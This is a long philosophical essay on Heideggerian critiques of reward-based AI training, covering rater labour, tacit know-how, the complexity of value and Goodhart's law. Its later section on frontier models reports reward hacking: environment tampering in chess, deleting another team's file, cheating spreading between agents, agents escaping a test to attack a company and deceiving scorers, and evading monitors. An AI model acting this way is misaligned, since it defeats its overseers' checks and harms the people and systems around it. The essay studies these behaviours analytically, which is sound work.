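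The union study also describes how vendors manage this labour. Of the workers surveyed, 69% had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those thought it was often too short for accurate work. A fact-checker with five minutes per task called herself "a factory worker for knowledge". Eighty-five percent of respondents said vendors expected them to be on call when there were no tasks. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers, and only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks.

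Heidegger's phrase for standing reserve, "on call for further ordering", describes these workers almost literally, and fits them better than the labels. But the study recruited people through social media and worker networks, so it probably attracted those with grievances. Many of them also valued the flexible hours, and some had made friends and took pride in the work. Being on call is also not degrading in itself, as the example of firefighters shows.

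### Exploitation and how people appear

Most of what is wrong here can be explained without Heidegger. Low wages and unpaid waiting are exploitation on any ordinary account, and the remedies are better pay, clear rules and the right to bargain. Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the Data Labelers Association in Kenya is already campaigning over low pay. Surveillance is a separate complaint that doesn't depend on Heidegger either. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, whose platform Outlier has more than 900,000 freelance workers. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) alleges that the company tracks workers invasively and makes them pass biometric checks before they can earn money.

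The Heideggerian claim objects to how people come to appear, so it should apply equally to a lawyer paid $400 an hour. Her verdict on two draft arguments goes through the same five operations as Helen's. Normally she would advise a client and have to answer for the advice, whereas the developer wants only the verdict. Yet a lawyer who marks law exams also judges arguments without a client, and nobody thinks this makes her a resource. The claim therefore seems weak for a well-paid expert who rates answers a few evenings a month.

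The enframing argument is stronger when the data comes from people who were doing something else. OECD's *Meta's AI Employee Tracking Tool Raises EU Privacy Concerns* (2026) describes a tool that collects detailed data on how Meta's employees behave at work, in order to train AI agents. Employees objected for reasons other than low pay. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes an entrepreneur with a profitable app who asked a friend at DeepSeek about technical trends. The friend advised the entrepreneur to stop making products and sell data. Records of what users do reportedly sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each, or roughly $150 to $440. The users had presumably opened the app for their own reasons, much as the Rhine, in Heidegger's example, was a river before it became a supplier of power.

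Everyday ratings of chatbots are another case. Users who check a system's outputs are usually unpaid, as Just Tech's *Data Work and Its Layers of Invisibility* points out. Someone who rates a condolence letter after sending it knows the colleague and how the letter was received, which Helen did not. A thumbs-down records none of this, and training on such ratings can teach a system to flatter. These cases are objectionable partly because of privacy and unpaid work, but also because an activity with its own purpose has become valuable mainly as a source of something else. The entrepreneur was only tempted, though, and could evidently still see the app as a product for its users.

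### Ballots, surveys and medical trials

Losing context cannot be what makes people a resource, because surveys, elections and medical trials also turn judgements into stored records with little context, and hardly anyone thinks they degrade the people who take part. A secret ballot discards even more than Helen's label does. It leaves out the voter's reasons, hesitation and, for the voter's protection, identity. A patient in a drug trial may have to reduce a bad night to a seven on a pain scale.

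Consent is one possible difference. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports Scale AI's reply that it discloses its practices and requires contributors to consent to them. That consent may not mean much for someone with few other options, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs and graduates who can't find jobs among the better-paid trainers. Even free consent wouldn't settle the question, because people may freely agree to work that treats them as interchangeable, and a compulsory census can still treat residents as citizens.

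Purpose matters too, since trials aim to help patients like the ones who take part. But a hospice could commission Helen's ratings to help grieving families, and she would still be clicking on letters under a time limit. Elections differ from Helen's work because voters help to choose who governs them, but this can't be what sets trials apart, since participants have no vote on whether regulators approve the drug.

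The best candidate is whether people can answer back. A trial patient can report a symptom that nobody asked about, and the doctor has to take it seriously. A voter who dislikes every candidate can stand for office. Helen may think the writer ought to visit instead of sending either letter, but she has to choose one. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues similarly point out that in safety training, raters who pick the less harmful of two answers may still be picking a harmful one. Raters also find it hard to dispute how vendors judge them. Only 14% in the union study found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. One business expert said that a non-expert had marked down their answer, and that managers advised raters to raise their average with more good work instead of appealing.

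By this standard, a telephone poll with five fixed answers is closer to Helen's job than to an election. That seems right, although a poll takes ten minutes and Helen may do her job all week. Her position would change only if her answer could change the question. A comment box would not be enough, because the vendor could sell the comments as richer data.

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues suggest how that might happen. They argue that it is a mistake to treat alignment as mainly a technical problem, because communities keep renegotiating their values. In their view, designers should therefore shape the institutions and procedures around a system as well as the system itself, and the people it affects should help negotiate what counts as safe. They also welcome a method that shows raters the simulated consequences of an answer before they judge it. This would restore some context, since Helen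 could see how the colleague might take each letter, but she would still have to pick one. The institutional proposal goes further because raters could object to the choice itself. Both proposals are compatible with the mathematics of reward, so although Step 2 fairly describes much of the present industry, vendors and developers could organise the work differently and still train on the results.

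### When a model does the rating

Developers can also replace Helen with a language model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, engineers give the model the instructions, the request and both letters, ask which letter is better, and train on its answer as if a person had given it. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that this costs about a tenth as much as human rating. They object that a model's criticisms are not based on reasoning. That objection is hard to maintain now that developers train models specifically to reason. Their other worry, that underpaid raters have an incentive to let a language model do their tasks, is still a good one. When raters do this, developers buy a model's preferences believing they are human.

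AI feedback weakens step 2 as stated, because engineers no longer need a fresh human judgement for every comparison. It also removes the labour complaint for each task it takes over, although the rater may lose the income. But it supports the Heideggerian reading in another way, because standing reserve has to be replaceable, and here a person's judgement and a model's output are interchangeable as long as the trained system performs equally well. One rater in the union study had already drawn this conclusion: "it's obvious they would prefer that I were a robot". The model that replaces her learned to judge from what people wrote and chose earlier, so it still draws on a store of human judgement.

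Mercor's revenue grew by 70% while AI feedback was widely available, so models have not simply replaced people in this market. 虎嗅网 reports that demand has shifted from labels towards tasks, practice environments and programs that check results, and that suppliers now also build scoring rules. An expert who writes a scoring rule has to state reasons, so this work keeps some of the reasoning that is lost when Helen clicks. A Heideggerian could reply that vendors have just found a way to extract the reasons too.

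The Heideggerian reading can't be tested if both the use of human raters and their replacement by models count as evidence that people have become a resource. It needs a case that would count against it, and juries suggest one. Many people would still want a jury even if a program could predict its verdicts perfectly at a tenth of the cost, because they think a defendant should be judged by other people who can argue, refuse to agree and ask the judge a question. If AI developers kept human raters for similar reasons after models had become just as accurate and cheaper, that would be good evidence that they saw raters as more than a supply of labels.

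## Unspoken know-how and the complexity of value

Even with a comment box, Helen might not have been able to say what made one letter gentle. Much of what people know about treating each other well is similarly hard to state, and if they cannot state it, engineers apparently cannot put it into a reward. This is one reason to believe step 3 of the five-step argument, that whatever does not fit the form of a reward drops from view.

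### Knowing more than one can tell

Background know-how is practical understanding that people act on but have not stated, and perhaps could not state. The idea comes from Heidegger's *Being and Time*, and the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used it to criticise AI research from the 1960s onwards. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus (1988) explain it with Heidegger's example of a hammer. A carpenter who hammers well relies on a context of nails, boards, houses and the people who live in them, which Heidegger called a world, but need not have it in mind as a set of facts. Heidegger allowed that this context could be described as a system of relations, but said that the relations "resist any sort of mathematical functionalization".

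The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for something similar, meaning that people know more than they can tell. A cyclist who starts to fall steers into the fall, and Polanyi gave a formula relating the curve to the speed and the angle of lean. Hardly any cyclist knows the formula, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright. So tacit knowledge can follow a rule that someone else can state. Dreyfus suspected that no such rule exists for much of everyday life.

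Dreyfus came to think of ethics as a skill of this kind. In an interview, *Becoming Skilled in Doing What's Appropriate* (Shields, Dorn and colleagues, 1996), he compared "always tell the truth" with telling a learner driver to change gear at ten miles an hour. A learner who follows that rule stalls on a hill and starts listening to the engine instead. Similarly, someone who follows the rule about truth and tells a very sick friend how bad they look may regret it and learn from that. Dreyfus thought an ethical expert responds to each situation without consulting principles and can't explain the response by citing any.

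This leaves no outside test of who the experts are, as Dreyfus admitted. He described a study in which people watched videos of paramedics giving CPR and tried to pick out the experts. Beginners could not, competent paramedics picked other competent ones who followed the same rules they did, and only experts recognised the experts. If tact works the same way, a reward model trained on competent raters would score a textbook letter of condolence above a better one. The evidence is thin because Dreyfus did not say who ran the study, but a laboratory could test whether tact works this way by comparing the letters that hospice chaplains choose with those that ordinary raters choose.

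Philosophers disagree about how much know-how can be put into words. *Dreyfus Searle Debate* (2019) examines Dreyfus's long argument with John Searle over whether people could state their practical knowledge as propositions. It leans towards Dreyfus but questions whether his account of the background is faithful to experience.

### The regress of rules

Dreyfus also had an argument, taken from Ludwig Wittgenstein, that does not depend on describing experience correctly:

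1. To follow a rule, a person has to recognise the situations it applies to.
2. If the person recognises them by a second rule, they also have to recognise where the second rule applies.
3. Nobody can work through an endless series of rules.
4. So anyone who follows a rule at all must recognise some situations without one.

Suppose the company that makes the condolence assistant writes the rule "Leave out painful details". The father's last months were painful, but a son who nursed him through them may want someone to mention them. The company adds "unless the reader was closely involved", but then somebody has to judge what counts as close involvement. *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* (1998), a set of class notes, gives the example of a rule for recognising plants, which needs further rules about leaves, bark and the colour green. If people eventually recognise something without a rule,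 it could equally be said that they recognise plants that way in the first place.

That question suggests more than the argument proves. The regress shows that some recognition happens without rules, but perhaps only recognition of simple things such as green. It also applies to people who interpret rules, whereas machines need not interpret anything. A thermostat follows its rule because a circuit closes when the room gets cold. In human brains, the regress presumably ends in some physical process too. The argument counts against writing tact out as instructions, but a machine might still acquire tact in some other way.

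Historical evidence better supports the claim that rules depend on a great deal of unspoken know-how. Dreyfus and his brother recount that Edmund Husserl, Heidegger's teacher, spent twenty-five years trying to spell out what people take for granted about everyday objects. He kept having to include more of their common sense, and in old age he called the work an "infinite task". In the 1970s the AI researcher Marvin Minsky tried to represent common sense as data, hoping that a few hundred thousand facts would be enough. The brothers report that within five years he was calling AI one of the hardest problems scientists had ever taken on.

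### A very long description

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reached a similar conclusion without drawing on Heidegger. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007), he imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that makes any outcome its user specifies more likely. The user's elderly mother is in a burning building, so the user asks for her to be as far as possible from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. A human rescuer would never have considered blowing up the building, so the user did not think to rule it out.

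Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He measures the size of a morality by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that would produce all of a person's judgements. He expects this program to be very long, though finite because a brain is finite. This claim is usually known as the complexity of value.

*Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) adds that leaving out a single part of human value could destroy almost everything worthwhile. A mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom might replay one excellent experience forever. Yudkowsky says that a full defence would draw on three-quarters of his earlier posts, so the essay mostly states this conclusion without defending it. The example also depends on a mind powerful enough to arrange the whole future. If the assistant that plans Maria's weekends had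 no notion of boredom, it might send her to the same restaurant every Saturday, but she could complain.

Yudkowsky and Dreyfus agree that no short list can capture what people value, and that people overlook most of what they want because it seems too obvious to mention. But Yudkowsky thinks a complete description exists, however long, while Dreyfus thinks that people who act well are not following a description, and that there may be no theory of what they do.

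A trained neural network suggests how both could be right. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, form a file of definite length that produces judgements, and Yudkowsky requires nothing more of a description. But Dreyfus and Dreyfus point out that labels for what each unit in a network detects may have to change when the network learns one more example. They infer that the labels never captured the structure of the subject. A network might therefore reproduce tact without containing an account of what tact is. So "nobody can specify this value" could mean either that nobody can write the value out or that no system can contain it. The regress supports the first claim, but Step 3 needs something closer to the second.

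### What behaviour leaves open

Another way to avoid writing values out is to infer them from what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone is not enough to infer what a person wants. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. The person's behaviour is π = p(R). An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R.

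Suppose an observer knows exactly what Maria would do in every situation, including her monthly drive to see Tom. She may value his company and plan fairly sensibly. She may want nothing and behave this way anyway. Or she may want to avoid Tom but be so bad at getting what she wants that she always does the opposite. All three explanations predict the same trips, and the observer already knows everything she would do, so watching her longer would not help.

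Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do in such cases, does not help here. The observer can turn a sensible account of Maria into its opposite by reversing the sign of her reward and having her planner reverse it back, which adds almost nothing to the length. The account on which she wants nothing is probably shorter than the sensible one, since it does not have to separate her mistakes from her wishes. That separation takes a lot of detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A good account of a person would need to include the strength of each such bias.

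Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. One might be that people usually like the friends they visit regularly. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. People must share many of them, because they often agree about one another's motives.

When engineers use the Bradley–Terry model in RLHF, they assume that raters' mistakes are random. If raters consistently chose longer letters because length looked like effort, the reward model would be trained to favor length as though people valued it. More comparisons from the same raters would reinforce the error.

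This is the strongest version of the claim that data leave something out. It partly meets the first condition for a real limitation, because no amount of behavioural data removes the problem, though a better assumption might. Armstrong and Mindermann compare judging another person's irrationality to social skills, which feel simple but are very hard to define as an algorithm. This resembles Dreyfus's view, but they hope that a few explicit assumptions and enough data will solve the problem, which Dreyfus would probably have doubted.

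### What language models learned from text

Dreyfus also expected trouble for machines that learn from examples instead of rules. Any two things are alike in countless ways. He told his interviewers, for example, that he and his coffee cup were both material objects in Lexington, Kentucky. To generalize correctly from its examples, a network has to use the similarities that people notice. Dreyfus thought these depended on having a human body, desires and emotions, and that a network without them would learn the right things only by luck.

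An opponent raised with Dreyfus the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind and paralysed all her life and had learned what she knew from books that people read to her. Dreyfus replied that she still had to balance in her chair and knew how to upset people. He conceded to Shields and colleagues that it would be a serious objection to his view if someone who could barely move from birth came to understand things as others do.

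Language models have no bodies and learned mostly from text, yet they can write a tactful letter of condolence without any engineer having defined tact for them. The novels, quarrels and advice columns they learned from seldom state this know-how, but they contain many examples of people using it.

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) tested how people judge moral advice from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, against advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist column in the *New York Times*. The researchers took twenty dilemmas from the column, all published after GPT-4's release, and had the model answer each one, with one of Appiah's replies as a guide to style. The 187 participants were 100 people recruited online, 69 MBA students, and 18 academics and clergy. Some rated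 single answers without knowing who had written them, and the average difference between GPT-4 and Appiah was 0.11 points on a seven-point scale, too small to distinguish from chance. Others saw both answers and chose the more useful one, which was GPT-4's 57% of the time.

In a second experiment with 642 people, participants chose a human adviser 72.6% of the time when they had seen only the dilemmas. This fell to 53.2% when they could read both pieces of advice with the sources marked, and to 46.3% when the researchers hid the sources.

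Dreyfus said that only an ethical expert can judge another, so the ratings from academics and clergy matter most here. They chose GPT-4's answer 55.5% of the time, but only eleven of them made this comparison, so the result is compatible with a preference either way. Dreyfus might also have denied that a professor of ethics is an ethical expert. The researchers collected these ratings in autumn 2023, and models have improved greatly since.

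Style may explain some of the results. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing their source and preferred GPT-4's to those of university students. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes this preference to GPT-4's writing style. Meincke and colleagues reduced the problem by matching Appiah's style. They also cite a study in which people rated advice from a later model, GPT-4o, above Appiah's, though the model may have seen some of the columns used in the study during training.

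All these participants judged written advice, and nobody followed it to see how things turned out. Giving written advice is also the kind of moral skill that a system trained on text should find easiest. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with Dreyfus's prediction that a network without a body would not see the similarities that people see.

A weaker version of the worry survives. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. It raises the question of whether smarter models tend toward utilitarian reasoning because respect for personal rights is harder to operationalise. If so, the part of morality that is harder to state would be losing influence in training, though not disappearing. Two dilemmas are too few to establish this, and the developers' own moral views could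 also explain the change.

### Recognising values and acting on them

In October 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that models like GPT-4 had weakened an older case for pessimism. On his reading, Yudkowsky and others at MIRI had expected that it would be hard to produce a function that judges outcomes about as well as a person does. GPT-4 came close, and anyone could ask it for a judgement. Barnett did not claim they had thought an AI could never understand human values.

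His critics replied that understanding had never been the main difficulty. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, complaining that people were misrepresenting it. He wrote that the essay concerns what engineers would have to get a superintelligence to want, not what it could predict or understand.

Recognising what people value is not enough to make a person or an AI system act on those values. A con artist may know exactly what a lonely widower values and use that knowledge to rob him. Similarly, a model that can explain why nobody should guess a stranger's password may still guess one if its training rewarded that, as some of Anthropic's practice environments did. Barnett's point still matters in practice because laboratories now use models as graders. A grader that recognises tact can reward it without anyone having written a definition, which removes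 one obstacle that the Outcome Pump's user faced. However, the trained system may care only about the grade and not about tact.

This dispute leaves Yudkowsky in a better position than Dreyfus, who thought that machines would lack understanding. Shakeri accepts that deep learning has overcome the limits of explicit rules, but asks what a machine is doing when it succeeds. Shakeri argues that models handle uncertainty but not ambiguity. An assistant might be 60% confident that the writer of a condolence letter had known the father, but Shakeri thinks it could not recognise that some situations call for commitment instead of a probability. In practice, an assistant can ask the writer or decline to guess. Shakeri also links ambiguity to having something at stake, but this link, like the appeal to care, yields no prediction about the letters.

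Step 3 is therefore wrong if it means that training leaves out whatever people cannot state, because people can often show it and a system can learn from that. Know-how is more likely to go missing when people neither state it nor show it in anything engineers collect. Dreyfus talked about nurses who help a patient die with dignity and bring the family in at the right moment. Much of that skill consists of small things done in person, such as knowing when to stop talking, and little of it is written down. Models should therefore be worse at this kind of care than at giving the advice found in advice columns, although video and robots may eventually supply some of what is missing. This prediction could be tested.

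Know-how that a model does learn is as hard to inspect as the unstated assumptions Shakeri finds in trained networks. Anyone at the company could read the rule "Leave out painful details" and object on behalf of the son before the assistant wrote any letters. If the assistant learned its tact from examples, the company may not find out that it makes no allowance for him until he receives the letter.

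## What happens when a proxy is optimised

The company might never notice that its assistant overlooks the son as long as the assistant writes letters much as people do. The omission matters more when training pushes hard for a higher score, because training then favours any change that raises the score, regardless of its effect on qualities the score leaves out. This is the second half of step 3, that whatever does not fit the reward drops from view. The Heideggerian critics come closest here to something engineers already say.

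### Goodhart's law

Engineers know the problem as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in 1975 that a pattern found in statistics usually breaks down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen, which would look roughly like this for letters of condolence:

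| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also selects for error in the score | The top-scoring letter was partly lucky in its judges |
| Extremal | The measure tracks the goal only within the usual range | Warmer letters are better, up to the point where they gush |
| Causal | Acting on the measure doesn't affect the goal | Caring people write longer letters, but padding a letter doesn't add care |
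| Adversarial | Somebody with other aims exploits the measure | A firm that sells letters stuffs them with phrases the judges like |

Manheim and Garrabrant say that the regressional variant "cannot be avoided" with any inexact measure. The variant is fairly mild, though, so it supports Heidegger less than the quotation suggests. Suppose real tact and errors in the score both follow a bell curve and vary by the same amount. A letter that scores two points above average can then be expected to be one point above average in tact. The score exaggerates the difference, but higher-scoring letters are still more tactful on average.

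The other variants can do damage. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional variant with the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. It calls the extremal variant especially worrying because a system's behaviour can change sharply with little warning. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often the measure is wildly wrong. If a reward model scores nearly every letter about right but gives a few terrible ones enormous scores, a thorough search will find the terrible ones.

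### A proxy that leaves something out

Goodhart's law alone doesn't show how bad the result can be. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works this out for a proxy that includes only some of the things a person cares about. In its model, a person values several goods, always prefers more of each, and has limited resources to divide among them. A machine keeps reallocating those resources to increase the proxy.

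Suppose Maria has twelve free hours a week to divide between friends, exercise and rest. The value of her week is √a + √b + √c, where a, b and c are the hours she gives to each, so each extra hour on an activity adds less than the one before. The best division is four hours each, which gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.0. If her planning assistant maximises a proxy that counts only friends and exercise, √a + √b, it will assign six hours to each of those and none to rest. This raises the proxy from 4.0 to 4.9 but lowers the real value of her week from 6.0 to 4.9.

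Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted good ends at its minimum. The proof is that if Maria had any rest left, the assistant could turn some of it into exercise and score higher, so the process would not have settled. This holds even though friends and exercise count in the proxy exactly as they do for her. The assistant can still leave her better off if she had been spending all twelve hours with friends, because her week was then worth only about 3.5.

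Their second theorem is that the loss has no limit if an omitted good can fall far enough and if, roughly speaking, any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. Maria's rest can't fall below zero, so she loses at most 1.1 compared with her best week. But suppose the assistant can also take hours from her sleep, and each hour lost subtracts 1 from the value of her week. If it takes twenty hours, she has sixteen hours each for friends and exercise, and the proxy rises to 8 while the real value falls to −12.

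So what the reward omits does drop out, in the sense that nothing in the optimisation protects it, and nobody has to intend this. But the theorems support the Heideggerian argument less than they seem to. They describe what Maria cares about as amounts of three goods that combine into one number, and Heidegger objected to that kind of description. And if the proxy had included rest, maximising it would have given her the best possible week, so the problem in this model is the omission rather than maximising itself.

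Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the list doesn't have to be complete if the person can keep revising it and the machine doesn't change anything that isn't on it. Starting from 6, 6 and 0, Maria could ask the assistant to trade only between friends and rest. That gives 3, 6 and 3, worth about 5.91. She could then ask it to trade between exercise and rest, which gives 3, 4.5 and 4.5, worth about 5.97. Further rounds bring her as close to 6.0 as she likes, though no single proxy includes all three goods, but she has to notice what she is short of. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is also hard to make a machine avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

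### Overoptimisation in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far engineers could push a language model towards a higher score before its answers got worse. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies. The gold score rose at first, then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

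One of their methods was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. For this method the gold score followed a simple curve:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the choice of answers has moved from the starting model, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers, and falls back to its starting value when d is 4. If a better reward model halved β, the peak would double to 2 and move to d = 4, or the best of about 24 million answers. Improving the proxy therefore delays the decline, perhaps beyond the point anyone will reach, but under the formula the gold score still eventually falls. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

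Larger reward models and more comparisons to train them on both led to higher gold scores. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model helped less. It had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings. The proxy and gold scores both came from reward models, so the experiments could show the two scores diverging but could not detect a loss that had not been quantified.

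Failure doesn't always shrink smoothly as a proxy improves. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that give a small reward to something useful only as a means. Suppose a planner earns 100 points when Maria goes on a long trip and 2 points for each day she saves for one. After a trip she is too broke to save for 99 days, so travelling earns about 1 point a day, while saving forever earns 2. This small error in the proxy means she never travels, but reducing the reward for saving to half a point would fix the problem completely.

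A proxy can also fail because the system gets better at optimising it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments, including a traffic system. With some proxies, the true reward dropped suddenly as the models became more capable. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger language models did not overoptimise more than smaller ones.

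### Cheating by frontier models

Much recent work on the most capable models concerns reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. In a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, language models had to beat a chess engine that was too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game's environment in 88% of its runs and never won a normal game. The older o1-preview tried to tamper with it in 36% of 123 runs.

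Newer tests cover more models and more ordinary tasks. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public comparison of 20 models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It lists the share of runs in which each model's agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

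| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The individual figures are imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself. Neither the imprecision nor these sales could explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

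Cheating rates also depend heavily on the instructions models are given. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 runs. Without a rule against cheating, models cheated in 33.0% of runs. Detailed rules and a threat of automatic failure reduced this to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under the stricter instructions. Cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure. Earlier audits had missed most of the cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, found it in only 0.3% of logs from the same benchmark, but cautioned that its figures reflected what its tool could detect.

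Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, before there was any teammates' work to see. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 34% of those that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected. These agents were picking up cheating from one another, which a fault in one task's scoring would not explain.

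These are tests of models after training. They measure habits that training may have left behind, while Gao and colleagues watched the optimisation itself.

### Two diagnoses

When a system scores well on a proxy but does badly at the intended task, an engineer concludes that the proxy was wrong or was optimised too hard, while a Heideggerian concludes that the mistake was treating the matter as something to optimise. They can agree about every failure described so far and still disagree about how to prevent more of them.

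In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) takes an engineering position unusually close to the Heideggerian one. Baum starts from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Faisal, about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer. Baum attributes this sort of behaviour to a training process centred on reward.

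Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing a task and loses 10 whenever a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If it keeps the rules, it finishes 20% of the time and averages 2 points. If it breaks them, it finishes 90% of the time and the monitor catches it 30% of the time, so it averages 9 − 3 = 6. The monitor would have to catch more than 70% of violations for keeping the rules to score higher, and further training may make the agent better at evading it. Baum argues that such training favours treating safety rules as obstacles to get around instead of as evidence of what people intended. A Heideggerian would describe the problem in much the same way, since the rule now matters only as a possible loss of points. But Baum wants to improve training rather than end it, by finding a method in which more training produces more safety.

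The Heideggerian diagnosis makes a different prediction only if it implies that some of the failure will remain however good the proxy becomes. The spread in Gray Swan's results is relevant to this, though less directly than it seems. Training on rewards is standard among the leading developers, so if the form of optimisation determined how often agents cheat, their models should cheat at similar rates. Yet the highest rate is nearly eighty times the lowest. Rates also vary within a single company, from 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon.

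*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), supports the same interpretation. AISI found that every model it checked in its hacking tests sometimes tried to cheat, but that more capable models did not do so more often, and it concluded that the details of training make a substantial difference. OpenAI partly attributed the better alignment of GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of the model with the lowest rate of cheating, to its grading during reinforcement learning. So a repair that kept the form of optimisation probably contributed to the improvement, which counts against step 5, the claim that such repairs inherit the original fault.

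There are two reasons to be cautious about the low rates. Baum points out that an agent able to recognise alignment training may learn to respect safety rules only in situations that resemble it, and a published test might be one. More importantly, Gray Swan's scenarios test for shortcuts that an evaluator can identify, such as a deleted file. They wouldn't detect a condolence letter that pleased every judge but hurt the son. The spread is good evidence that developers can make cheating rare, but it provides hardly any evidence about goods that nobody thought to check.

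### Limiting the optimisation

Engineers can also keep the same proxy but optimise it less strongly. A satisficer accepts any option that scores above a threshold. A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, starts from the options an ordinary person might choose and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of them. Suppose one in every thousand letters that people write is manipulative, and the reward model mistakenly scores it highest. A maximiser that considers all thousand will always send that letter, while a quantiliser that picks from the top 10% will send it one time in a hundred.

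Most RLHF already includes a penalty for straying from a reference model, which has a similar purpose. But *Catastrophic Goodhart*, cited in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), found that this penalty is not enough when the reward model's rare errors are enormous.

By Heidegger's definition, all three methods are adjustments within enframing. Somebody chooses the 10% to secure an acceptable risk, and securing a result is calculative thinking. But the methods change how a system treats what people value. Above its threshold, a satisficer no longer treats more tact as better. A quantiliser relies on how people already write, including know-how that nobody has scored. Both methods go at least part of the way towards treating tact as something other than a quantity to increase.

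Whether a limit on optimisation counts as leaving the frame depends on the reason for it. An engineer limits optimisation because the proxy may be wrong, and would have no reason to keep the limit if the proxy were perfect. A Heideggerian would still have a reason to keep it. Suppose the son learns that his letter was the best of a thousand drafts. Even if no letter could have been better worded, he might have preferred his friend's clumsy first attempt. Scoring the drafts more accurately would not help, because the selection itself bothers him.

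The engineer can reply that the son's reaction also matters, so a perfect score would include it. That is fair, but the system could then score just as well by hiding the other 999 drafts as by not writing them, so the engineer would have to add a penalty for hiding them. This would still be improving the proxy, but the highest-scoring option might now be to stop optimising the letter.

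## Systems that change the preferences they serve

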